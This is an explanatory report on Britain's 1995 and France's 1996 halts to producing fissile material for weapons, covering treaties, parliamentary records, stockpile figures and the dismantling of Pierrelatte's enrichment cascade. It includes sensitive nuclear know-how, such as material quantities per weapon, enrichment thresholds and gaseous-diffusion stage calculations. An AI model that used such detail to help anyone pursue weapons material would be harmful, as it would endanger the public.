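# The British and French halts to fissile material production and the dismantling of Pierrelatte and Marcoule

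## What are fissile materials, and what does a production halt stop?

Fissile materials are those that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. Every nuclear weapon needs them, in practice highly enriched uranium (HEU), separated plutonium, or both. Neither occurs in nature in a usable form, so states make them in large industrial plants. In April 1995 Britain announced that it had stopped making fissile materials for weapons. France announced the same in February 1996 and began dismantling its uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte and its reactors and reprocessing plant at Marcoule, both in the Rhône valley.

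When the nucleus of a fissile atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the least amount of material in which the reaction keeps going, and a bomb works by pushing its material well past that point in an instant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts who estimate the world's stocks, says in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* that the Nagasaki bomb contained 6 kg of plutonium. About 1 kg of it fissioned, releasing as much energy as some 18,000 tons of chemical explosive. The US government has since declassified that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a more modern weapon, and the Panel infers that one made with highly enriched uranium (HEU) could need about 12 kg.

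### Enriched uranium and plutonium

Natural uranium is almost entirely U-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, with only about 0.7% U-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. The two isotopes (forms of the same element with different weights) behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants must separate them using a weight difference of about one percent. Older plants, including Pierrelatte, used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Each barrier enriches the gas so little that it must pass through thousands of them to become highly enriched uranium (HEU). Present-day plants use centrifuges, which spin the gas so fast that it presses against the wall with more than 100,000 times the force of gravity, and the heavier molecules gather slightly more towards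 the outside.

Uranium with less than 20% U-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors run on LEU enriched to no more than 5%. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapon designers usually want over 90%, which is called "weapon-grade". The 20% threshold comes from weapons experts' advice to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear plants, about the lowest enrichment for a bomb of practical size. That threshold may be too high, because studies cited by Frieß, Kütt and colleagues in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025* found that uranium enriched to little more than 10% could make a practical weapon.

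Plutonium is made in reactors, where U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays within days into plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of that plutonium absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core. Operators producing plutonium for weapons therefore remove the fuel early. Weapon-grade plutonium usually contains more than 90% plutonium-239, while the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel contains 50–60%. Reactor-grade plutonium is harder to design a bomb with, but it is still dangerous. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a Nagasaki-type bomb would yield about 1,000 tons of TNT even if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment.

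The plutonium is still inside used fuel so radioactive that workers can only handle it remotely. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from that fuel, behind heavy shielding. A plutonium programme therefore needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. If a state closes only the reactor, it can go on reprocessing its backlog of used fuel.

### What a halt leaves behind

A country that stops producing fissile material still has everything it made before, and that material decays very slowly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years. Impurities do build up in old plutonium, but chemists can remove them, so the material stays usable on any timescale that matters to a government.

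Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is not fissile, but modern warheads depend on it. Just before the core implodes, a mixture of tritium and deuterium (another heavy form of hydrogen) flows into its hollow centre. The two fuse in the heat and release a burst of neutrons, which causes much more of the plutonium or uranium to fission and typically raises the yield of that stage about tenfold. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, and *Nuclear Deterrence*, a page from the Savannah River Site, which processes the gas for US warheads, gives the loss as 5.5% a year. Without fresh supply, a stock falls to a quarter in about 25 years. A state that wants to keep its warheads working has to make more tritium, buy it, or recover it from retired warheads.

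Tritium also comes from reactors, so a country can stop making fissile material for weapons and still run a military reactor, as Britain and France both did. France's two Célestin reactors at Marcoule made tritium until December 2009, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*, and over their lifetime they also produced 700–800 kg of weapon-grade plutonium.

The stocks that outlast a halt are large. For the start of 2025 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), estimated about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium worldwide. Some 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them, which means that no state had pledged to keep that material out of weapons and that it did not come from a civilian programme. Frieß and colleagues give these figures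 for the two countries:

| | Plutonium in or available for weapons | HEU in or available for weapons | Production stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.2 tonnes | 22 tonnes | HEU 1962, plutonium 1995 |
| France | about 6 tonnes | about 25 tonnes (give or take 6) | plutonium 1992, HEU 1996 |

Six tonnes of plutonium would be enough for about 1,500 warheads at 4 kg each, and France had officially declared fewer than 300. The IAEA estimates that a state with working factories and a tested design could turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, and pure oxides in one to three weeks. France has said it will use material from the warheads it retired in the 1990s to build new ones as necessary.

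So a halt sets a ceiling on an arsenal, and for France and Britain that ceiling is well above the arsenals they have had. A halt would constrain a state with a small stockpile much more, such as Pakistan, which has roughly 0.6 tonnes of plutonium and 5.5 tonnes of HEU and is still producing both.

### Safeguards and the treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including Britain and France, and commits its parties to pursue disarmament. All its other members have given up nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, under which the IAEA, or Euratom within the European Union, uses accounting and inspection to detect any diversion of nuclear material. A production ban that also covered the five and the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT would need a new agreement. The UN General Assembly called for one, the proposed Fissile Material Cutoff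 Treaty (FMCT), in 1993. Negotiations belong to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva, which has 65 members and works by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*. The CD has not produced the treaty. The NPT is also under strain. Its review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026).

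### The naval-fuel exception

Submarines complicate a production halt because some of them run on the same highly enriched uranium (HEU) that goes into bombs. An HEU core is compact and long-lasting. Ritchie writes in *The UK Naval Nuclear Propulsion Programme and Highly Enriched Uranium* (2015) that the current British core should last the reactor's life of 25 to 30 years without refuelling, and that only Britain and the United States use weapon-grade uranium for propulsion. French submarines use low-enriched uranium (LEU).

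When the British government announced in 1995 that it had ceased production of fissile material "for explosive purposes", the wording did not cover submarine fuel, because a reactor is not an explosive. Britain could still enrich uranium to 93% for its navy without breaking its word. Similarly, the Soviet Union stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988, but production for other uses, including military ones, has continued in Russia.

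The NPT contains a similar gap for states without nuclear weapons. Ma and von Hippel (2001) trace it to Article III, which requires safeguards to prevent diversion from peaceful uses to explosives but does not mention military reactors. Some non-nuclear states were interested in nuclear-powered ships when diplomats drafted the text. To use the gap, a state must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and confirm that the material will not go into weapons. Inspectors then lose their normal access while the material is in naval use.

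The 1993 call for a cutoff treaty likewise covers production for "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", which leaves out naval fuel, and the US Navy has been keen to keep it that way. A Conference on Disarmament paper quotes an American speaker as saying, only half joking, that Washington would not allow "the FMCT tail to wag the Nuclear Navy dog". Frieß and colleagues put the American naval reserve at 84.7 tonnes of HEU. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, roughly what a first bomb would take, so the reserve would be enough for about 3,000 bombs. Inspectors would struggle to track such material, since Ritchie reports that Britain guards its submarine reactor technology even more closely than its warhead production. Philippe (2016) argues that a cutoff would be far simpler to verify if no one could divert HEU from naval fuel.

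### Pause, moratorium, dismantling, treaty

News reports often use "halt" for situations that differ a good deal in how firmly they hold.

| | Whom it binds | Who can check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pause | Nobody | Intelligence services and satellite analysts; inspectors if the state admits them | An order to restart |
| Declared moratorium | The government that declared it, politically and perhaps legally | The same people, who now have a public promise to check against | That government's own decision |
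| Dismantled plant | Nobody, but the plant cannot run | Visitors to the site; satellites for whatever shows from above | Construction of a new plant |
| Binding treaty | The states that joined | Inspectors, if the treaty provides for them | Withdrawal or breach |

A pause can end quickly. North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 under a deal with the United States that left the reactor standing. The deal broke down in December 2002, and the reactor was running again by February 2003. A pause can also last for decades without any promise to maintain it. China appears to have stopped making HEU for weapons in 1987 and plutonium in 1991, but it has never declared a moratorium.

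Britain and France both declared a halt to production, and such a declaration can be legally binding. In the early 1970s New Zealand took France to court over French nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and French leaders said publicly that the tests would stop. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that these statements had created a legal obligation, which resolved the dispute. *Word Made Law*, an article on the ruling in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes the court's test, which requires a state to give its undertaking publicly and "with an intent to be bound". No other state has to accept the promise or offer anything in return. No court has applied this test to the halts of 1995 and 1996, and intent would probably be the hard part to prove.

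Checking a moratorium is difficult even with a cooperative government. The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They have instead made voluntary offers, under which the IAEA chooses what to inspect from a list the state draws up. *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a summary published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2000, describes how safeguards were applied in Britain. The reactors at Calder Hall went under Euratom safeguards after the halt. Those at Chapelcross stayed outside because they still made tritium, but in 1998 the government put the reprocessing of their fuel under safeguards, and any new plutonium would have appeared at that step. The ministry also audited its past production and found 0.3 tonnes more plutonium in stock than its records could explain, which it blamed on poor bookkeeping in the 1950s and early 1960s.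 No plutonium was missing, but the discrepancy equals about 37 significant quantities at the IAEA's 8 kg each, and outsiders with less access could hardly account for past production more accurately.

Dismantling a plant stops production there without relying on a government's promise. For each plant under its safeguards, the IAEA keeps a list of the equipment and structures essential to its operation. A plant that has lost these cannot restart simply because a minister orders it. How long it would take to replace them, and who would notice, varies from case to case. Dismantling leaves in place existing stocks of fissile material and any other plants in the country that could do the same work.

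A treaty also binds later governments, unless one of them withdraws. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and withdrew for good in January 2003. Inspections can also lapse while an agreement remains in force. Under a 1997 agreement with the United States, Russia may not use about 15 tonnes of its weapon-grade plutonium in weapons, and American monitors have the right to check. The International Panel on Fissile Materials believes the agreement still stands but the inspections have probably stopped.

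## What did Britain announce in 1995 and France in 1996?

On 18 April 1995, the British Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, announced that Britain "has ceased the production of fissile material for explosive purposes". The announcement took up one sentence of a long speech in New York, where the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were deciding whether to extend the 25-year-old treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. Britain wanted an indefinite extension without conditions. Many non-aligned states thought the five nuclear powers had disarmed too little to deserve that, and a time limit would have let these states keep pressing them to disarm. Hurd (1995), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review*, listed the cuts Britain was making to its own forces, including 21% fewer warheads by the end of the decade than in the 1970s. He then called for an early start to talks on a "Cut-Off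 Convention", now known as the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT), and said he was announcing the halt in production "to remove any doubts about our commitment to this process".

In this sentence Hurd states a fact but makes no promise about the future. He gives no date for the last production and names no plant. Three days later the British delegation circulated *The United Kingdom and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UK Government, 1995), which repeated his words, still in the past tense. Usborne (1995), in *Britain bans fissile material for weapons*, reported in the *Independent* that Britain had "committed itself formally" to ending production, which is more than Hurd had said. The test from the New Zealand case is whether a state intended to bind itself. If a court applied that test, the past tense would help a British government that wanted to resume production.

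The announcement reversed a policy that ministers had defended until shortly before. On 13 July 1992 the United States decided to end its production of weapon-grade material. Three days later an MP asked about a multilateral ban. The Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg welcomed the American decision, but said that British production would continue at the minimum level that the deterrent and the navy's reactors required, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament. In February 1994 another MP asked whether Britain was still producing for weapons. The defence minister Jonathan Aitken replied that policy had not changed and that production stayed at "the minimum level required to meet defence needs" (Hansard 1994). If the delegation's paper is right, Britain had by then been ready for some weeks to negotiate a treaty against such production.

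In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament (CD) agreed to set up a committee to negotiate the treaty, and by April Britain also needed votes in New York. Usborne thought Hurd's remarks were more symbolic than practical and were aimed at the non-aligned states. The United States and Russia had already made similar commitments. Janet Bloomfield, chair of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, said the government was asking for an unconditional extension "on the basis of flimsy claims".

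### The answers in Parliament

Llew Smith, a Labour MP, soon asked what arrangements the government would make for international inspectors to verify the halt. David Davis, a Foreign Office minister, mentioned none in his reply, according to Hansard. He said Britain had made the announcement to show its commitment to a treaty, which should contain "appropriate verification arrangements". He expected negotiations to begin in Geneva in June. They did not, so the inspections he had left to the treaty did not happen either.

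Another Labour member, Alan Simpson, asked what the announcement meant for Calder Hall and Chapelcross, the two power stations where Britain made its military plutonium. Davis's answer of 27 April again concerned the Geneva talks and did not mention either station (Hansard, 1995). Simpson also asked the Ministry of Defence whether it would transfer its fuel-grade plutonium at Sellafield to the civil stockpile. This plutonium came from fuel that had stayed in the reactors too long to produce weapon-grade material. The defence minister Nicholas Soames replied, "We have no such plans" (Hansard, 1995).

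The ministry had never wanted that plutonium for warheads, but it kept the material from inspectors to conceal how much weapon-grade plutonium it had made. The UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the full version of the ministry's historical account, explained why five years later. Calder Hall and Chapelcross could make only a limited amount of plutonium in total, so an outsider who knew their capacity and their output of the lower grade could have worked out roughly how much of the rest was weapon-grade.

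The government was just as secretive about the size of the weapon stockpile. In June 1995 Lord Henley, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that the government did not normally comment on military stocks of fissile material, according to Hansard (1995). In March 1996, soon after the United States had published its own plutonium history, Smith asked the prime minister, John Major, whether he would encourage other countries to do the same. Major replied that successive governments had not revealed such details, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1996). For the first three years of the halt, outsiders therefore had no official figure for the stock and no figures for what was being added to it.

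The next government changed this in its Strategic Defence Review of July 1998. It published the size of the stock and declared 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium surplus to military needs. It also put the plutonium that Soames had declined to transfer under Euratom safeguards. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the amount at Sellafield as 4.1 tonnes, more than the whole weapon stockpile.

### Uranium: a halt 33 years old

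Britain had stopped making highly enriched uranium (HEU) for weapons in 1962. Its gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst in Cheshire, which had started up in 1953, served both the military and civil research. In June 1962 Lord Hailsham, the science minister, told the Lords that supplies were now good enough to reduce the plant's output, with the loss of about 500 jobs. He said supplies were fully adequate for the deterrent and agreed, when asked, that they would also meet changing civil needs for years to come (Hansard, 1962).

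In November an MP asked why the plant was closing, and Denzil Freeth, the junior science minister, replied that it was not. He said the operators would gradually reduce output to the lowest level at which the plant could keep running, so that it could meet any later rise in civil or military demand, and that this would take until at least the end of 1963 (Hansard, 1962). Neither minister said that Britain had finished making HEU for bombs, and the public heard only about a cut in output and some redundancies.

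Capenhurst's diffusion plant then made low-enriched uranium (LEU) until 1982. British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), the state company that had taken over Britain's fissile material plants in 1971, closed it because centrifuges could do the same work far more cheaply, and later dismantled it. Britain thus dismantled the plant that had made its weapon uranium, as France would do at Pierrelatte, but for industrial reasons unconnected with any disarmament policy.

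The British navy still needed HEU after 1962, and the United States supplied it. A 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement allowed the two countries to exchange nuclear materials. According to the UK Government's account, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979 and received 7.5 tonnes of HEU and 6.7 kg of tritium in return.

Around 1980 the government planned to make some HEU at Capenhurst again and buy the rest. In June 1982 the Defence Secretary, John Nott, announced instead that a new plant at Capenhurst, separate from the civil ones, would partly enrich natural uranium and the Americans would finish the enrichment (Hansard, 1982). Nott said this would cost less overall and give BNFL more of the work. In January 1989 the defence minister Tim Sainsbury confirmed that the US Department of Energy would further enrich some British LEU under that plan (Hansard,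 1989). Hurd's 1995 announcement did not affect this arrangement because it did not cover naval fuel.

### Plutonium: when did production stop?

In practice, the 1995 announcement was about plutonium, which Britain had made for weapons at three places. The first was Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, where engineers began work in 1947 on two reactors known as the Piles. These made plutonium for the early bombs until a fire in one of them ended production in 1957. Calder Hall, on the same site, started up the first of its four reactors in 1956, and Chapelcross, in southern Scotland, followed in 1958 with four more of the same type. Both stations also sold electricity to the national grid. Fuel from all eight reactors went for reprocessing to Windscale, which BNFL renamed Sellafield in 1981.

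A reactor of this kind can produce weapon-grade plutonium or cheap electricity well, but not both at once. Weapon-grade plutonium required removing the fuel early, which used more uranium and meant more handling, while cheap electricity required leaving the fuel in. According to the ministry's account, the operators produced for weapons only when the ministry asked, and otherwise ran the stations for power and held them as a military reserve. In December 1985 the defence minister Norman Lamont told the Commons that there was "no early requirement" to replace them (Hansard).

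The account gives no dates for these periods. Finding them would have required an exhaustive search of the records of fuel leaving each reactor, and the results might still have been incomplete. The account does list how much plutonium Sellafield delivered each year to Aldermaston, the Berkshire site that makes the fissile parts of British warheads. The yearly figures add up as follows.

| Financial years | Plutonium delivered from Sellafield to Aldermaston |
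|---|---|
| 1952/53 to 1963/64 | 2.25 tonnes |
| 1964/65 to 1969/70 | 6.94 tonnes |
| 1970/71 to 1979/80 | 3.67 tonnes |
| 1980/81 to 1981/82 | under 0.1 kg a year |
| 1982/83 to 1985/86 | 0.55 tonnes |
| 1986/87 to 1988/89 | under 0.1 kg a year |
| 1989/90 to 1994/95 | 1.25 tonnes |
| 1995/96 | 21 kg |
| 1996/97 to 1998/99 | under 0.1 kg a year |

The peak in the late 1960s has little to do with bombs. Between 1964 and 1969, Britain sent about 4.1 tonnes of plutonium, part of it from civil power stations, on to the United States in the largest of three exchanges. Aldermaston also sent plutonium fuel to a civil research reactor at Winfrith in Dorset.

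Usborne wrote in 1995 that Britain had barely produced weapons material since 1979 and had relied on recycling old warheads. That fits the table's two empty years at the start of the 1980s, but not the 1.8 tonnes that Sellafield delivered from April 1982 to March 1996. Some of this was old material, since Aldermaston had sent about 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in scrap and residues back to Sellafield for recovery between 1980 and 1986. Even if the deliveries included all of that plutonium, roughly 1.2 tonnes remain, equal to about a third of the stockpile that Britain held in 1999.

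Plutonium was delivered some time after the reactors produced it. The fuel had to finish its time in the reactor, cool and go through reprocessing, and the plutonium then had to travel south and could also wait in store. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, estimates that Calder Hall made weapon plutonium in 1956–64, in the late 1970s and in the middle to late 1980s. The last period could account for much of what arrived from 1989 onwards. Hogg and Aitken may therefore have used "continuing production" to mean that the reactors were still making plutonium, or only that plutonium was still being separated from fuel already discharged.

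The figures show at most that Calder Hall and Chapelcross made military plutonium at intervals from the late 1950s, and that the flow to the warhead factory at Aldermaston ran at 170 to 270 kg a year until March 1995. Britain had therefore not quietly given up production long before Hurd announced the halt, less than three weeks after that financial year ended. Aldermaston received another 21 kg in the new financial year, perhaps from earlier work, and almost nothing after that.

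### What closed the British plants

None of these plants closed because of the 1995 decision. A fire had already shut down the Windscale Piles, and the diffusion plant at Capenhurst had also closed before then. Calder Hall and Chapelcross continued to generate electricity after the decision.

Seven years later BNFL brought forward the closure of all eight reactors. Martiniussen (2002), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, quotes BNFL's chief executive, Norman Askew, calling this a "tough but necessary commercial decision". Calder Hall stopped in March 2003. Chapelcross, which had been due to start closing in 2008, stopped in June 2004. The reprocessing line at Sellafield ran until July 2022. It had always handled fuel from Britain's first civil power stations as well, at first in separate campaigns so that their plutonium would not spoil the weapon-grade material.

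Britain could stop easily because these plants had both civil and military uses. Electricity customers and civil fuel contracts paid for the reactors and a reprocessing line that the military no longer needed. The halt changed what the operators did with the fuel, which left little for a visitor to see, since a Magnox reactor (the British type at both stations) looks the same from outside whether its fuel stays in for months or for years.

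### France: tests, missiles and plants

France ended production as part of a much larger package. President François Mitterrand had suspended nuclear tests in April 1992. His successor, Jacques Chirac, took office in May 1995 and within a month announced a last series of eight tests in the Pacific. He said France would then sign a complete test ban. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), he also planned to study closing the missile site on the Albion plateau in southern France, which held the country's only land-based strategic missiles.

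The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which designs the country's warheads, says in its exhibition text *La signature du TICE par la France* (2026) that France considered a final series of tests indispensable before it could rely permanently on computer simulation. The tests brought international protests and a boycott of French goods, according to *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test* by the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that monitors nuclear explosions. Chirac stopped after six tests. The last, on 27 January 1996, released as much energy as 120,000 tonnes of conventional explosive.

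The table combines the dates from the CEA with those in FAS's *Nuclear Weapons*, a page on France from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Date | Fissile material | Tests and missiles |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | | Mitterrand suspends tests |
| November 1992 | France stops making weapon-grade plutonium | |
| June 1995 | | Chirac announces a last series of eight tests |
| 27 January 1996 | | Sixth and last test |
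| 29 January 1996 | | Chirac ends testing for good |
| 22–23 February 1996 | Chirac announces the end of production and the closure of the plants | Chirac gives up the Albion and Hadès missiles and the Pacific test site |
| 30 June 1996 | France stops making HEU for weapons | |
| 24 September 1996 | | France signs the test-ban treaty |
| June 1997 | | France destroys the last Hadès missile |
| End of 1997 | The Marcoule reprocessing plant closes | |
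| End of 1998 | | France has destroyed the Albion missiles |

Britain had already stopped production when Hurd made his announcement. Chirac confirmed that France had stopped making plutonium for weapons, which had happened under Mitterrand more than three years earlier. He also announced a decision to stop making HEU for weapons, but Pierrelatte kept producing it for another four months.

### January or February?

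Sources disagree about when Chirac announced the halt. Another CEA panel, also from 2026, dates it to January 1996, while the International Panel on Fissile Materials gives 22 February.

Chirac's announcement in January 1996 concerned nuclear tests. On the evening of the 29th, he spoke for two minutes at the start of the main television news, on less than half an hour's notice. Dejevsky (1996), in *France calls a halt to nuclear test programme*, reported that he declared the latest test to be the last and repeated his intention to sign the test ban. The CEA quotes him on the end of testing and the reliable, modern defence that the tests had given France. Neither account mentions Pierrelatte, Marcoule or fissile material.

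Chirac discussed the plants on 22 February, in a 45-minute television interview about reforming the armed forces that dealt mostly with the end of conscription. The Irish Times' *Chirac announces end to conscription and a smaller, modern army* reports that he called the six tests technically "perfect" and said they guaranteed the French deterrent for the next 50 years. He said France could therefore reduce its stockpile and close its test site and its plant for plutonium and weapon-grade uranium. (The newspaper mentions one plant, but there were two, on separate sites.) The next day he addressed officers at the École militaire in Paris. A Senate report from that June, de Villepin's *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire* (1996), also dates the outline of the reform to 22 and 23 February. The January date almost certainly comes from confusion with the end of testing.

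*The new-style Armed Forces* (1996), the government's summary of the reform, has the clearest official wording from that week. It says that the plants at Pierrelatte and Marcoule "are to be closed" because France needed less material, had enough in stock, and could reuse material from dismantled weapons.

France then put the decision to Parliament, which Britain never did. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire* (1996) is the bill that set defence spending for 1997 to 2002 and became law that July. Its first article approves an attached report on defence policy, one sentence of which states that Pierrelatte's *usine haute* (the "high plant", at the upper end of the enrichment process) and the Marcoule plant will close. This gave the halt a firmer basis than a minister's speech, but the law does not forbid production, and a later programming law could set a different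 policy.

The report says that the land-based missiles and the test installations in the Pacific "seront démantelées" (will be dismantled), but only that the two fissile material plants "seront fermées" (will be closed). According to the later chronology on the FAS page, France also decided in February 1996 to dismantle the plants. That may well be true, since work at Marcoule began the following year. But in the first half of 1996 the French public and Parliament heard mostly about closure.

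### Why did France demolish its plants?

France's reasons for stopping production are easier to establish than its reasons for demolishing the facilities. Chirac was cutting the arsenal. He gave up the 18 missiles on the Albion plateau, which, as a minister explained to the Assemblée nationale, were older than the submarine missiles and easier for an enemy to destroy. He also gave up the Hadès, a short-range missile that worried the Germans because it could reach no further than Germany. *The new-style Armed Forces* says that he decided on its final withdrawal after talking to Chancellor Helmut Kohl. The ballistic-missile submarine force went from five boats to four, and the Mirage IVP bombers lost their nuclear role. These cuts released warhead material when France already had plenty, so new production would have added to a surplus.

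Cost was also a factor. Chirac wanted a more effective and less expensive defence, an aim that his prime minister, Alain Juppé, repeated to deputies in March, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1996). The reform set equipment spending at about 86 billion francs a year, down from the 104 billion implied by the previous programming law. The nuclear forces had taken 31.4% of the equipment budget in 1990, and the government wanted their share below 20% by 2002. A diffusion plant with no customers was an obvious cut. However, these documents contain no estimate of how much the closures would save, and demolition requires heavy spending before it produces any savings.

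The third motive is diplomacy, for which the evidence from 1996 is thinner. *Major military maneuvers* (1996), a French newsletter on the reform, says that France would scrap its fissile material plant, close the test site and dismantle the Hadès "as part of a campaign to promote a global test-ban treaty". France had good reason to want such a campaign after the protests of the previous autumn. The CEA's panels, written thirty years later, give this motive much more weight. They say that France sought major, unilateral and irreversible disarmament measures, and that the end of production limited the number of weapons while the test ban limited their quality. They also describe the dismantling as a political decision in line with "strict sufficiency", the French doctrine of keeping no more nuclear force than deterrence requires. The government's summary of February 1996 attributed the closure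 to needs, stocks and recycling.

A surplus of HEU seems enough to explain the halt, without any diplomatic motive. Cost explains why France did not keep Pierrelatte running in case demand returned, as Britain had done with Capenhurst in 1962. Pierrelatte had no civil work to support it, because a much larger diffusion plant on the neighbouring site already served the power stations. Marcoule's reprocessing plant did have civil work, on fuel from France's old gas-cooled power reactors, but the last of those reactors had shut in 1994. Once both plants had closed for good, France would eventually have to dismantle them, because they were contaminated and expensive to guard.

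Diplomacy probably affected the timing and publicity more than the decision. France began dismantling the buildings almost at once, although owners of old nuclear plants often leave them locked for decades. It called the work irreversible and, from 2008, invited foreign diplomats, experts and journalists to see the results. According to CEA's *Les mesures françaises complémentaires* (2026), it did so partly to encourage the other nuclear-weapon states to follow. In that sense, demolition turned a saving France was going to make anyway into a disarmament measure it could show to others. Britain had less to show because its plants were still operating.

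| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Plutonium in practice, as HEU production for weapons had ended long before; the wording leaves out naval fuel | Plutonium and HEU for weapons |
| Last production | HEU in 1962; plutonium by early 1995, with a last 21 kg reaching Aldermaston in 1995/96 | Plutonium in November 1992; HEU on 30 June 1996 |
| Legal form | One sentence in a minister's speech, repeated in a conference paper | A presidential announcement, then a sentence in the report that Parliament approved with the 1997–2002 programming law |
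| Verification | None arranged in 1995; Euratom safeguards later at Calder Hall and, from 1998, on the reprocessing of Chapelcross fuel | None in the 1996 texts; visits by invitation from 2008 |
| Fate of the plants | Capenhurst diffusion plant closed in 1982, Calder Hall in 2003, Chapelcross in 2004, the Sellafield line in 2022, none of them because of the halt | Pierrelatte closed in 1996 and the Marcoule reprocessing plant in 1997, and France began dismantling both |

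## How was the Pierrelatte enrichment plant taken apart?

When Pierrelatte stopped making highly enriched uranium (HEU) on 30 June 1996, its four buildings, with 120,000 square metres of floor, were full of contaminated machinery whose design was secret. *D&D of the French High Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Behar, Guiberteau and colleagues, 2003), presented at a conference in Arizona while the work was under way, is the fullest public account of the dismantling. Two of the four engineers who wrote it worked for the military branch of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which owned the plant, and two for COGEMA, which ran it and later became part of the AREVA group. They were also looking for business, and in their conclusion they recommend their employers for similar jobs at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. That hardly affects their counts of stages and drums, but it is a reason to treat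 their schedule with some caution.

### Why enrichment takes so many stages

The plant worked with uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that is a gas when warm. A molecule weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains U-235 and 352 if it contains U-238. At the same temperature, both kinds have the same average energy of motion, so the lighter molecules move faster, by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. They therefore hit the porous barriers slightly more often, and the gas that gets through contains slightly more U-235. A perfect barrier would multiply the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by 1.0043, which is called the ideal separation factor.

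Natural uranium is 0.711% U-235, which is one atom of U-235 to about 140 of U-238. At 90% there are nine atoms of U-235 to every one of U-238, so the ratio has to rise about 1,257-fold. If every stage multiplied it by the ideal factor, the number of stages would be

ln(1,257) / ln(1.0043) ≈ 7.14 / 0.00428 ≈ 1,670.

Real barriers separate isotopes much less effectively. *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (Philippe and Glaser, 2014) gives an average separation factor of 1.0014 for a single diffuser at Pierrelatte. A diffuser is a vessel packed with thousands of thin porous tubes, which are the barriers. Each stage had two diffusers, connected so that part of the gas recirculated, which raised the factor to about 1.00193. The same calculation then gives 3,700 stages, but the plant had only 2,096.

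The plant could manage with fewer stages because each one sent gas backwards as well as forwards. About half the gas entering a stage passed through the barriers, became slightly richer in U-235 and went up to the next stage. The other half, now slightly poorer, returned to the stage below. Without this return flow, a tonne of uranium would have shrunk to less than one atom within a hundred stages. The return flow also widens the difference in enrichment between neighbouring stages, to as much as twice what a single stage adds. Philippe and Glaser's cascade equation includes this doubling, which lowers the minimum to about 1,850 stages. A working plant needs more than the minimum because drawing off product narrows the differences again, and because some stages are needed to extract U-235 from the waste stream.

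With one diffuser per stage, Pierrelatte would have needed at least about 2,550 stages to reach 90%, more than the 2,096 it had. The reported factor is a rounded average, so the fit is only approximate. Two diffusers per stage make 4,192 in total, which agrees with the round figure of 4,000 in France's *Dismantling of plants for the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2010), a paper for that year's NPT review conference.

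### The four units

Pierrelatte's stages were divided among four units, each feeding the next. The table combines figures from Behar and colleagues and from Philippe and Glaser.

| Unit | U-235 in its product | Floor area | Stages | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low plant | 2% | 51,000 m² | 480 | 1982 |
| Middle plant | 7% | 33,600 m² | 384 | Three-quarters in 1982, the rest in 1996 |
| High plant | 25% | 12,700 m² | 320 | 1996 |
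| Very high plant | 90% or more | 22,700 m² | 912 | 1996 |

The very high plant had almost twice as many stages as the low plant but took up less than half the space, because it handled only about a sixtieth as much gas. Every stage had a compressor to push the gas through the barriers and a heat exchanger to cool it afterwards. The operators kept the air in the halls at 55 °C because the gas turns solid inside the pipes if it gets too cold.

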